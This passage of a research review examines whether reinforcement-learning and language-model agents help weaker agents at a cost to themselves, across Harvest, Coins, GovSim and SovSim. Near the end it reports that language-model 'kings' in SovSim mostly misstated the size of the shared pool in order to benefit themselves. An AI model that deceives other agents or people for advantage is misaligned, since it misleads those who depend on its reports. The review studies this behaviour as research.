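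In every group that reached the door, the same agents pulled in every episode, so nobody helped them in return. Their pulls are costly helping, with a known loss to the puller and a known gain to the others. The agents had equal abilities, though, and those who benefited ended up richer than those who pulled. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes, the agents shared the pulling more evenly, but the group reached only about a quarter of the best possible return.

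### Does the added reward cancel the sacrifice?

The definition of costly helping counts only the game's own rewards and excludes what an agent gains from its added reward. One could object that this gain cancels the sacrifice. For example, when a 60° agent makes the five-player gift, its shaped reward rises by 0.15. Similarly, if a designer gave an agent an added reward of 2 for every pull of the orchard's lever, nobody would call the agent self-sacrificing for pulling it.

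This objection would also rule out sacrifice by people, since someone who gives money to a stranger because they care about the stranger is doing what they prefer. The psychological theory that McKee and colleagues drew on separates the *given* payoffs, which the rules of a game set, from the *effective* payoffs, which also reflect the player's preferences. Andreoni and Miller measured generosity in given payoffs, and by that standard the 60° agent loses 1. If the lever stopped delivering apples to anyone, this agent would have no reason to pull it, because its extra reward depends on someone else's gain. The agent that gets 2 per pull would carry on, because it would still receive its own reward.

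A harder version of the objection is that the given payoffs may not matter to the agent at all. A person who gives away money could have used it for something else they wanted. Under the linear rule, a 90° agent puts no weight on its own apples, so it would have no reason to pick any if it were alone with a tree. It is odd to say that this agent sacrifices apples, even though its score falls. The claim is more convincing for a 60° agent, which would pick apples when nobody else was affected but gives some up when others gain enough. So before calling a gift a sacrifice, a tester should check that the agent pursues that reward when it is alone.

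Both the shaped reward and the reward for eating apples are only training signals, and the agent no longer learns during a Melting Pot test. If the shaped reward therefore doesn't compensate the agent for the apples it gives away, then forgoing the reward for eating them isn't a loss to it either.

Evolution separates reward from fitness more clearly. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, an agent learned from its extra reward, but that reward did not count towards selection. A network that led an agent to lose apples for others' benefit therefore had a cost in Hamilton's sense, however much extra reward the agent got. Similarly, an animal that enjoys feeding its young still uses energy that it could have used for its own survival.

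If designers reward agents for others' gains and the agents then help, the experiment mostly confirms that training worked. It doesn't show that the agents would help without the added reward. It is also weak evidence about motive, since different added rewards can produce similar behaviour. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* describes agents whose extra reward comes mainly from an aversion to having a worse reputation than their peers. An agent that cleans the river for its reputation may give up as many apples as one that cleans because it values others' rewards.

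## What do trained agents do when another agent is weaker?

The rules in the previous section treat a gap in rewards as a sign of selfishness, which works only if agents who behave alike also earn alike. An agent that gets half as much reward from every apple falls behind even when everyone cooperates, and a rule that penalises inequality treats this gap the same way as one caused by exploitation.

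Demir and colleagues studied unequal versions of Coins and Harvest, in which some poorer agents stopped moving and others apparently attacked the richer ones. The proposed fix restores cooperation, but does so by leaving the inequality out of the comparison. Other researchers have built smaller environments in which one agent needs another's help to get food or to escape. The agents that could help often did, though most of them stood to lose very little.

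### Unequal Coins and Harvest

In the social dilemmas described so far, the payoffs $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$ are the same for every player. Demir and colleagues call a sequential social dilemma *asymmetric* if, in some state, two agents $i$ and $j$ differ in at least one of them:

$$R_i \neq R_j, \quad S_i \neq S_j, \quad T_i \neq T_j \quad\text{or}\quad P_i \neq P_j .$$

The inequalities that define a dilemma must still hold for each agent separately. They don't determine which agent is weaker, and sometimes neither clearly is, because one agent may earn more than the other when both cooperate and less when both defect.

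A standard agent earns 1 for each apple or coin it takes. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Four other types of agent follow different reward rules.

| Type | World | Difference from a standard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-reward | Both | Earns 0.5 per item; in Coins, its thefts cost the other player 3 |
| High-reward | Both | Earns 1.5 per item; in Coins, its thefts cost the other player 1 |
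| Wide-zap | Harvest | Its beam, which removes an agent for 25 steps, covers a larger area |
| Spawn-biased | Coins | After it takes the other player's coin, only its own coins appear for 25 steps |

Low-reward agents play against high-reward ones, and standard agents play against either wide-zap or spawn-biased ones. Coins has one agent of each type, and Harvest has five of each. Low-reward agents are weaker because they have a smaller endowment, while standard agents among wide-zappers have less power, but only if an agent fires. When Demir and colleagues prevented defection, wide-zap and spawn-biased agents earned the same as standard ones.

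Unequal rewards in Coins also change how much an agent gives up by leaving the other player's coin. A high-reward agent gives up 1.5 and spares the low-reward agent a loss of 1. The low-reward agent gains another 0.5 if it then picks up the coin, so the pair's total return stays the same or falls. A low-reward agent that shows the same restraint gives up 0.5, and the other player benefits by between 3 and 4.5, so the total rises. A tester who looked only at the total would therefore detect the low-reward agent's restraint but miss the high-reward agent's, even though the high-reward agent gives up more.

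Selfish agents took every coin they could, and their average return settled at about zero, as in ordinary Coins when both players ignore colour. Those with the spawn bias earned less than their standard opponents, because each theft filled the grid with their own coins, which the opponents then took.

In Harvest, selfish agents stripped the trees, and the low-reward ones zapped more than the high-reward ones. This difference probably comes from how the agents learned rather than from what they stood to gain, because halving all of a selfish agent's rewards halves the value of every option it has and leaves its best policy unchanged.

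### What happens when the poorer agents compare rewards

With inequity aversion, low-reward agents in Harvest stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues explain that the poorer agents received a heavy penalty for falling behind.

In this experiment the weight on envy was $\alpha = 3$, and the running totals faded by about 11 percent per step, so each reward counts in the comparison for the equivalent of about nine steps. If all ten agents eat apples at the same rate, each low-reward agent is behind five others, and the formula gives it a penalty of about 31 times what it earns from eating. To draw level, it would have to eat three apples for every one a high-reward agent eats.

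This doesn't fully explain why the agents stopped. If one low-reward agent stops eating while the other nine continue, it falls behind all of them and its penalty nearly doubles. Based on the formula alone, a low-reward agent should eat as much as it can. Perhaps it failed to learn this because its penalty also depends on how much five richer agents eat, many of them out of its sight, which makes it hard to tell how its own actions affect the penalty.

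Envy can have similar effects among equals. Mohamed and colleagues tested seven identical inequity-averse agents in a version of Harvest and found that, when they saw each other's true rewards, they either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total return fell to −1,935. This kind of failure can therefore occur without inequality, though inequality seems to make it more likely. Demir and colleagues had first tuned inequity aversion on a symmetric version of Harvest, where it did better than selfish learning.

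Social value orientation (SVO) caused a different problem. These agents had a target angle of 45°, which an agent meets when its total reward so far equals the average of the others' totals. If all ten agents eat at the same rate, both types still receive a penalty, because a low-reward agent has an angle of about 65° and a high-reward agent has one of about 32°.

A low-reward agent can get closer to 45° by earning more or by making the others earn less. If it zaps a high-reward agent, that agent's running total decays to about 6 percent of its value before the agent returns. Removing one high-reward agent's total from the average would lower the low-reward agent's angle from 65° to 61°, compared with 63° for removing another low-reward agent's total. A high-reward agent has no such reason to zap, because zapping anyone moves it further from its target angle.

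Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents targeted high-reward ones. Their evidence is indirect. Both types zapped equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. This would also happen if high-reward agents often zapped each other, for instance because they met around the same trees. The incentive to target high-reward agents is also small. With the penalty weight of 0.02 used in Harvest, a 4° improvement is worth about 0.035 over the 25 steps of a removal, less than a tenth of what a low-reward agent gets from one apple. But the difference in time out of the game disappeared under the revised rule, which suggests that the comparison of rewards contributed to it. A record of who zapped whom would show whether low-reward agents targeted high-reward ones.

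### The repair, and five missing years

Demir and colleagues make three changes to each rule. The first is to *normalise* rewards, which means placing each agent's running total $e_i$ on a scale from the lowest to the highest total that this agent has had so far:

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}} .$$

An agent at 0.67 is two thirds of the way up its own range, and agents now compare these positions instead of raw totals.

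The second change multiplies each agent's social penalty by a weight, $\phi_i$, which is meant to be larger for agents with more influence on the world. In unequal Harvest, high-reward and wide-zap agents had 1.5 times the weight of the others. In Coins, the high-reward agent had three times the weight of the low-reward one. The spawn-biased agent, however, had a lower weight than its standard opponent, perhaps because its supposed advantage was actually a disadvantage.

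The third change removes the need to see everyone's rewards at all times. An agent learns the normalised totals of the agents within its field of view and uses the most recent estimates held by those agents for the rest. Demir and colleagues call these rules Fair&LocalIA and Fair&LocalSVO.

They illustrate the first change with two prisoners, $i$ and $j$, who each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect. Prisoner $j$ has an earlier conviction, which adds five years to every sentence.

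| What they choose | Years served by $i$ and $j$ | Normalised scores of $i$ and $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 and 6 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Only $i$ cooperates | 3 and 5 | 0 and 1 |
| Only $j$ cooperates | 0 and 8 | 1 and 0 |
| Both defect | 2 and 7 | 0.33 and 0.33 |

A year in prison counts as a reward of −1. Prisoner $j$'s rewards range from −8 to −5, so when both cooperate, $j$'s score is $(-6+8)/(-5+8) = 0.67$. Prisoner $i$'s rewards range from −3 to 0, so $i$'s score is $(-1+3)/(0+3)$, which is also 0.67, even though $j$ serves five more years than $i$.

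In the original game, an envious $j$ has two reasons to betray a cooperative partner, because doing so cuts its own sentence by one year and shrinks its disadvantage from five years to two. After normalisation, the two prisoners are level when both cooperate, so defecting puts $j$ ahead instead of closing a gap, and the guilt penalty now discourages it.

The revised rules did better in all four worlds. With Fair&LocalIA, both agents in the unequal-reward version of Coins learned to take only their own coins. In Harvest, low-reward agents became active again, the apples lasted longer, and wide-zap agents used their beams much less. Demir and colleagues compared the original rules only with versions that had all three changes, so we don't know how much each change contributed. In Coins, every agent sees the whole grid, so the third change probably mattered little there.

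### Is it fair to leave out the disadvantage?

There are good reasons to normalise. Neither prisoner can change $j$'s record, so a rule meant to judge how cooperative they are should ignore it. The raw comparison also didn't help the weaker agents in Harvest, who were better off once they stopped comparing themselves with the high-reward ones.

Reward numbers may not be comparable between agents. A selfish agent behaves the same way when all its rewards are halved, so "0.5 per apple" could mean that the agent benefits less from an apple, or that its designer chose a different unit, in which case there is no disadvantage to correct.

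But if the units are the same, as they are for years in prison, normalisation removes the gap that would give one agent a reason to help another. Suppose both prisoners cooperate, and $i$ can serve an extra six months to take a year off $j$'s sentence. In raw years, $i$'s advantage would fall from 5 to 3.5, so an inequity-averse $i$ would agree if its guilt weight were above 1/3. On the normalised scale, the prisoners start tied at 0.67, and helping would move $i$ to 0.5 and $j$ to 1. Prisoner $i$ would lose six months and also incur an envy penalty, so it refuses however strong its guilt. Prisoner $j$ then still has to serve six years, which is hard to call fair.

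The heavier weights for advantaged agents don't solve this. Demir and colleagues compare them to progressive taxation, but the weight multiplies a gap between normalised scores, and that gap is zero when both agents are equally far up their own ranges. A high-reward agent with a large weight will try harder not to exploit others, but it won't share what it gains from better luck. If a low-reward and a high-reward agent collect the same number of apples, the rule is satisfied even though the high-reward agent ends up with three times the reward.

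An agent's range also depends on what it has managed to get, which may be far less than it could get with help. An agent that has never had more than one apple at a time scores 1 just after eating one, which means that by this measure it is as well off as it can be.

Normalising rewards is a reasonable way to judge whether agents cooperate. Raw rewards would be better for judging who needs help, provided there is some reason to think a given reward is worth the same to every agent.

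Agents that can see that others earn less don't necessarily help them. Mohamed and colleagues ran a version of Cleanup in which two of the five agents received a reward of 2 for each apple and the other three received 1. Under every rule tested, the two advantaged agents ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice the return. Even agents that could see everyone's true rewards did nothing to compensate the other three. However, the researchers had tuned the rules for equal agents and didn't test a strong penalty for earning more than others.

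A rule can also respond directly to need. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024), agents in a harvesting world with unequal resources learned shared habits. One was to throw berries to a neighbour with low well-being when the agent itself had high health and a medium supply of berries. These agents developed more such habits than a comparison group did. The sacrifice may be small for a healthy agent, but the help does go from a stronger agent to a weaker one.

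### Helping by widening another agent's choices

In Harvest, a low-reward agent can feed itself. Other experiments put an agent in a position where it can't get what it wants unless somebody helps. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper that had no information about what the other agent, the *leader*, was trying to achieve. They rewarded it for increasing the leader's *choice*, meaning the variety of states that the leader could reach. One of their measures is the entropy of the leader's state $n$ steps ahead,

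$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\log p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the leader will be in state $s$. If the leader is stuck in one cell, $H$ is zero. If it is equally likely to be in any of eight cells, $H$ is $\log 8$.

In one grid, a door separates the leader from an apple worth a reward of 1, and the door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there, which let the leader get the apple. The helper lost nothing because it had no other way to earn reward, so its behavior was helpful but not costly by this report's definition.

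The method can also backfire. In a second grid, the leader could reach an apple at the end of a narrow corridor without help, but some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance. The leader would have had few moves available inside the corridor, so keeping it out preserved its options but denied it the apple.

A third test was a game of tag in which the leader moved at 70 percent of its usual top speed. Three helpers learned to shield it from its pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers were trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the leader's choice was the better training signal because it changes at every step, while its reward changes mainly when it is caught. The lower speed made the leader physically weaker, but the helpers again had almost nothing at stake beyond a small penalty for leaving the playing area.

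These worlds contain only one agent to help, or one side to take. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander. Their assistant moves boxes around a small grid to help a user, while the bystander tries to reach its own goals. They measured the bystander's *empowerment*, roughly how much its next three actions affect the state of the world. In 27 to 96 percent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that acted randomly.

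In one layout the bystander started in a corner, trapped behind a box. The assistant, the stronger agent, could have moved the box at any time with very little effort, but it learned to leave it there because the user never needed to go to that corner. A random baseline assistant will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so the percentages include failures to help as well as actual harm.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that valued the bystander's empowerment as much as the user's. They compared it with the original assistant in 106 layouts where the original had disempowered the bystander. The modified assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less, so the user, rather than the assistant, made the sacrifice.

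### Trading places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, gave the helper something to lose. Their agent imagines swapping places with another agent and estimates how much reward it could collect from there. It learns from a weighted average,

$$y^{\text{emp}} = \beta\,y^{\text{self}} + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_a Q(s^{\text{swap}}, a),$$

where $y^{\text{self}}$ is the usual learning target for its own reward, $s^{\text{swap}}$ is the state with the two agents' positions exchanged, and $\beta$ is its selfishness. At $\beta = 1$ it is an ordinary selfish learner.

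In the first of two small worlds, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it survives, up to 500. When the two collide, the direction of the collision determines which one is hurt. An injured cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger to the robot, so the robot is safer if it hurts the cat. Less selfish robots hurt the cat less often, but they survived for fewer steps and learned more slowly. They eventually learned to survive without hurting it, so their shorter survival seems to have come partly from lack of skill.

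The second world has nine batteries and a randomly moving human. The first battery an agent collects is worth 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. If the robot takes all nine, it earns 5.4 and the human gets nothing. If it takes five and the human finds the other four, the robot earns 4 and the human 3.4, so the robot gives up 1.4 and the human gains 3.4. The ratio is even better for the first battery the robot leaves, which is worth only 0.2 to the robot but can be worth 1 to the human. This is costly helping if the robot could have reached all nine. Robots left more batteries as their selfishness fell, and the rewards were most equal at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the robot got fewer batteries than the human.

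The human is weaker only in that it doesn't plan, and the swap doesn't account for this. The term $\max_a Q(s^{\text{swap}}, a)$ is what the robot could earn from the human's position, using the robot's own skill. The robot therefore treats a distant battery as being as useful to the human as it would be to the robot, even if a random walker will almost never find it. Such a robot could leave resources that nobody collects while overlooking help that only a less able agent would need. It would also misjudge someone who wanted different things. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this second problem with the example of a robot that earns reward by plugging itself into a wall, which would not benefit a cat.

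### Rescue and its price

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. Some layouts contain a person trapped in a vat. The game neither rewards a rescue nor penalizes breaking a vat.

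To estimate what the trapped person would gain, the agent keeps a set of value functions $Q_k$, each based on a different random reward function. It then receives an extra reward,

$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[Q_k(s^{\text{other}}, a) - Q_k(s^{\text{other}}, \varnothing)\big],$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Because the rewards are random, the average mostly reflects how many places the person could get to, much like Franzmeyer and colleagues' measure of choice. The agent can get stuck in a vat too, and it uses that experience to estimate the person's situation.

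With this extra reward, the rescue rate rose from 0 to 99.8 percent when the vat stood to the side of the agent's route. When the vat was on the shortest route, agents trained only to reach the goal rescued the person 98.7 percent of the time, because they broke the vat to get past. A tester who saw only this layout might have mistaken that for altruism. Agents trained to reach the goal and avoid damaging their surroundings, but without the extra reward, left the vat intact, rescuing the person in only 0.3 percent of episodes.

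For comparison, Tong and colleagues tested Bussmann and colleagues' method. With it, the agent usually freed people whose vats were close to its route but did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

The new agent gives up some reward when it makes a detour, but very little. The grid is only seven cells by five, so a four-step detour, for example, would reduce its reward by 0.04, compared with the 1 it earns for reaching the goal. The person depends completely on the agent and can't return the help, which makes this a good test of those two conditions. However, the person never acts and has no reward of its own, so the benefit exists only in the agent's estimates and we can't compare it with the reward the agent gives up. Raising the penalty for each step until the agent stopped making detours would show how much reward it is willing to give up.

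In an earlier game, helping took more reward from the learner, and the other agent had goals of its own. One version in *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) put the other agent behind a locked door that only the learner could open, by pressing a button. Pressing it reduced the learner's reward by 1, plus 1 for each extra step needed to reach it, and the learner could win without doing so. The learner earned 10 for each of its own pellets and 5 for winning. Opening the door gave the other agent access to the pellets it sought. Learners that combined their own reward with an estimate of the other agent's reward opened the door at high rates and still won most of their games. The learner always loses reward by helping, and the rules of the game make the recipient weaker, but a single pellet is still worth ten times the penalty for pressing the button.

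None of these helpers had to notice another agent getting weaker over time. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) tested helping in that situation, using two agents that need food to keep up their energy. Only one of them, the possessor, has access to food and can pass some to its partner. The possessor didn't keep its partner supplied when it could see the partner's energy level but wasn't affected by it. It did when the researchers coupled the two agents, so that a fall in the partner's energy also lowered the possessor's. A coupled possessor that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food often, while one that could see it did so mainly when the partner needed it most.

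A follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), found the same pattern. It also included a world where the helper has to fetch a food pellet and carry it back to a partner that can no longer move. These helpers respond to weakness, but the coupling gives them a direct interest in relieving it. As with the reward rules in the previous section, judging whether this is sacrifice requires measuring the helper's energy without the coupling. When food is plentiful, the helper may be able to feed its partner without going hungry. A stricter test would make food scarce enough that each portion the helper gives away leaves it hungrier than if it had kept the food.

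## What do language-agent commons simulations measure?

Most of the agents described so far learned by trial and error. A language model can read the rules of a game, discuss them with the other players and start playing at once. Researchers have put such agents into commons simulations to see whether a group can live off a shared resource without destroying it. In the best-known simulation, GovSim, a group succeeds if its members limit what they take, but doing so usually earns them more as well. A newer simulation, SovSim, lets one agent take whatever three weaker agents leave. It also tells the agents when the game will end, which gives some idea of why the powerful agent limits what it takes.

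### A month at the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. In its main scenario, five copies of one language model play fishers called John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, who share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. The prompt explains the rules, including the payment of $1,000 per ton, and gives each fisher the goal of earning as much as possible in the long run. Each month has four steps. The simulation stops after 12 months, but the prompt doesn't mention this limit.

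1. Each fisher privately chooses how much to catch. If they ask for more than the lake holds, the simulation hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time.
2. A "mayor" announces what everyone caught, and the fishers discuss it in a group chat.
3. Each fisher writes down anything from the chat that it wants to remember.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good.

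Suppose that in the first month Luke catches 20 tons and the others catch 10 each. Together they have taken 60 tons, leaving 40, which double to 80. If all five now catch 6 tons each, 50 are left and the lake is full again a month later. If they all catch 10 instead, the stock falls to 60 and then to 20, and they empty the lake in the fourth month. Luke would end up with 44 tons, compared with 120 if everyone had caught 10 tons every month.

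The other two scenarios have the same mathematics. In one, shepherds share a pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a river that recovers over time.

The central quantity is the *sustainability threshold*, the most that the group can take without leaving a smaller stock for next month. If $h(t)$ is the stock in month $t$, the threshold is

$$f(t) = \max\{x : 2\,(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)\},$$

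which is half the stock. A full lake allows 50 tons, or 10 per fisher. Piatti and colleagues' measures are:

- *survival time*, the number of months before collapse, and *survival rate*, the share of runs that last all 12;
- *total gain*, one agent's catch over the whole run;
- *efficiency*, the group's catch as a share of the 600 tons it could take by catching 50 a month;
- *equality*, the same Gini-based score as before;
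- *over-usage*, the share of individual catches that exceed an equal share of the threshold.

In Luke's month, over-usage is 20 percent and equality is 0.87.

### When does restraint cost a fisher anything?

Piatti and colleagues note that even a purely selfish agent has to leave enough fish for later. Whether it should leave as much as the group would like depends on how the others respond. Suppose Luke catches 11 tons instead of 10 in the first month, so the lake starts the second month with 98 tons, and the fishers then fill it up again. (The table ignores the rule that catches are whole tons.)

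| What the other four do in the second month | Luke's catch in the second month | Luke's total for both months |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 10 tons each, as before | 8 | 19 |
| Catch a tenth of the stock each | 8.8 | 19.8 |
| Share the whole shortfall equally with Luke | 9.6 | 20.6 |

Luke would have had 20 tons if he had kept to 10 each month, so in the first two rows he does best for himself by holding back. Holding back leaves him worse off only in the bottom row. It counts as costly helping there because he gives up 0.6 tons and saves the other four a total of 1.6 tons.

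Restraint also reduces an agent's catch if the others strip the lake at once. If all five try to take everything, each gets about 20 tons. If Luke asks for only 10, he gives up about 10 tons to the greedier agents. The lake still collapses, and survival time is one month whether or not he makes this sacrifice.

In the twelfth month of GovSim, a fisher who holds back gives up fish without benefiting anyone, because the simulation ends before anyone can catch the fish left in the lake. The fishers don't know the end is coming, so GovSim can't show whether they would hold back without a future harvest to protect.

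Agents can get a perfect result without any concern for others. The learners in *Kant-Q* (2026) are simple programs that store a value for each possible catch and use no language. They learn a single catch size that all five fishers use. In a rebuilt version of the fishery, the fishers kept the fish stock alive for 12 months and caught 120 tons each. Because every fisher must take the same catch, the catch that is best for the group is also best for each fisher.

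### What the 2024 models did

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario, and only five of the models ever kept a resource going for 12 months.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |

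GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every run and the pasture in none, whereas survival should be similar in all three scenarios if it mainly reflects a model's willingness to hold back for others. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it has one quantity to track, while the pasture has two, grass and sheep.

Other results also suggest that survival depended largely on understanding the game. The researchers gave each model short reasoning tests, including one where it had to choose a sustainable catch on its own. Scores on that test accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models. This is only a correlation, and stronger models differ in other ways too, but many of the collapses look like mistakes rather than greed.

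Discussion also helped. Without it, the four best models overused the resource by 22 percent. More than half of what agents wrote in the chats was negotiation, mostly about catch limits, and they hardly ever threatened or punished anyone. The first chat comes after the first harvest, so groups that emptied the lake in that harvest never got to talk.

In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues prompted agents to *universalise*, or consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then survived about four months longer on average, and each agent's total gain rose by 29 units.

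The moral-reasoning prompt also gives the agents the sustainable limit, which many of the models struggled to work out, so better results with the prompt may not mean that the agents became more considerate. In the fishery, GPT-4o's groups survived for 12 months without the prompt and caught about 71 tons per fisher. With it, they caught 117. Without the prompt, they had left more fish than the lake needed to refill, which benefited nobody. The increase in fishing fits better with learning the limit than with becoming less selfish. Testing a prompt that gives the limit without mentioning what everyone does would show how much the moral question adds.

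A failed group can also score well on equality. Llama-2-70B emptied the lake in the first month of every run, yet its equality score was perfect because all five fishers took the same amount.

### The reproduction, and newer models

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery simulation with eight of the original models, running each three times. The same models passed and failed as before. Among the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 caught almost the full 120 tons per fisher. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month but lasted all 12 months with the universalisation prompt.

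Curvo and colleagues also replaced the shared resource with a shared nuisance: housemates have to remove rubbish before it makes the house unliveable, and each spends time and resources doing so. Nearly all the models now succeeded, including GPT-4o-mini, although this version was meant to be mathematically equivalent to the lake version. Some groups discussed taking turns, which they never did in the lake version. Curvo and colleagues compare this to loss aversion, the human tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. The models may also have been trained on a lot of text about sharing chores. Either way, a model's survival rate in one version of a commons problem is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

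Newer models generally do better, but not reliably. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a simulated fishery where each agent needs seven tons of fish a month to stay in the simulation. The fishery lasted 12 months in 72.5 percent of runs, and in 52.5 percent of runs it lasted that long without any agent starving. Most of these models are the smaller ones in their families, so the strongest current models may well do better.

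Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed the discussions and used Qwen3.5-35B for all five agents. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, the resource lasted for 26.5 percent of the 12 months on average. Asking agents to predict what the others would do helped in some versions and hurt in one, which Yuan and colleagues explain by noting that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. When they told the agents to work out a division of the harvest from what they could all see, with each taking the share for its label (A0 to A4), the resource lasted for 85.2 percent of the time.

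Both cases used the same model, and the new prompt concerned how to divide the work rather than how much to care about the others. Coordination alone can therefore produce a large difference in survival.

### Equal fishers with nothing to give

GovSim was built to study how groups sustain a resource, and it does that well. But it lacks three things needed to test whether agents will help weaker agents at a cost to themselves.

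All five agents have the same abilities and rules, and normally run on the same model. They can't transfer fish to one another. John can leave more in the lake, but he can't give any to Emma in particular. They also have no need for food, so an agent that catches nothing for six months can fish in the seventh as well as anyone. Rehm's version of the simulation adds a need for food, along with laws that let agents remove one another.

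Piatti and colleagues came closer to testing inequality when they added a newcomer to a group that had fished together for three months. The newcomer was told to make money even if no fish were left. Across all three scenarios, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent and equality from 94.4 to 71.7. The newcomer often gained from the others' restraint, but it had the same power to fish as they did and differed in its goals and its knowledge of the group's habits.

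Curvo and colleagues mixed models of different ability. When four DeepSeek-V3 agents fished with one GPT-4o-mini agent, the weaker model overfished in the first month. The DeepSeek agents suggested a limit of 10 tons each, and GPT-4o-mini agreed. The stronger agents also caught less than their share when necessary to save the fish stock. The weaker agent benefited because it kept its large first catch and could continue fishing.

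The stronger agents helped a weaker one, but this probably wasn't a sacrifice. In the earlier example, the lake ran out of fish in the fourth month when nobody cut back, so the stronger agents were also protecting most of their own future catch. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek agents, the lake collapsed in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues suggest a better case for future work, in which one agent will come to serious harm unless it takes more than the group's limit allows. Suppose Emma needs 15 tons this month. The other four could give up 5 tons between them by catching 9, 9, 9 and 8, which would keep the total at 50 and the lake full. Survival and efficiency would be the same as if everyone had caught 10. Over-usage would rise from 0 to 20 percent for that month, because Emma took more than an equal share, and equality would fall from 1 to 0.89. The others' generosity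 would therefore either leave the standard measures unchanged or make the group's results look worse.

### A king and three peasants

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, May 2026) introduced SovSim, which adds unequal power to a commons simulation. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each takes between $0 and $30 a round, in steps of $3. Whatever is left doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. The agents can't talk to each other, but they see a history of earlier rounds and how many rounds remain.

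If agent $i$ takes $z_i$ and the group leaves $P$ in the pool, its payoff for the round is

$$\pi_i = \frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{P}{4}.$$

Leaving money in the pool therefore pays everyone immediately, before it grows. An agent that takes one dollar less loses 1/3 of a dollar and gets 1/4 back, a net loss of 1/12. The other three agents gain 1/4 each. Within a single round, the total benefit to the others is nine times the cost to the agent, three times the ratio in the orchard.

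The design comes from Cox, Ostrom and Walker's (2011) experiment with human participants. Borah ran each of 11 models five times in each of four versions.

| Version | Who has more power | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, out of 55 | Average fall in a model's survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Nobody; all four choose at once | 52 | |
| Boss | A boss sees what three workers took, then takes up to $30 | 36 | 34.5% |
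| King | A king sees what three peasants took, then takes as much of the rest as it likes | 15 | 72.7% |
| King who may lie | The king also announces the size of the pool beforehand, truthfully or not | 7 | 87.3% |

Giving one agent more power made collapse much more likely. The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to be the reason, since replacing them with neutral names made almost no difference for the two models Borah checked.

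Kings caused many of the collapses. In one run, GPT-4o-mini's king took $72 of the $78 that the peasants had left in the first round. It treated the remaining $6 as a reasonable amount to leave for regrowth, but this was below the $12 threshold, which the prompts don't mention. In other runs, the peasants ended the game. Those played by o3 and o4-mini often predicted that the king would take everything they left, so they took the full $30 themselves. A low survival rate can therefore result from the weaker agents' predictions about the stronger one, as well as from how much the stronger one takes.

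A high survival rate can also hide which agents are holding back so that others can take more. In the boss version, all five of GPT-5's runs lasted 12 rounds. The pool survived because the three weaker agents, the workers, took only about $9 each per round, which left enough for the stronger boss to take the maximum, about $30. At those amounts, the boss earns $25.75 a round and each worker earns $18.75.

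With Gemini 3.1 Flash, the peasants took more than an equal share in all 12 rounds of the king version, while the king did so in only one. The pool always survived. If each peasant takes $18, for example, the king can take only $6 without shrinking the next round's pool. The king then earns $17 and each peasant earns $21. Taking $3 more would earn the king another 25 cents now but leave $6 less in the next round's pool. The king isn't making a sacrifice by earning less than the peasants if its alternatives are worse.

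When the king could lie, it misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models Borah examined most closely. Five of the six mostly understated it, which encouraged peasants to take less. A peasant that takes less for this reason helps the king, but only because it doesn't know how much is in the pool.

### The last round

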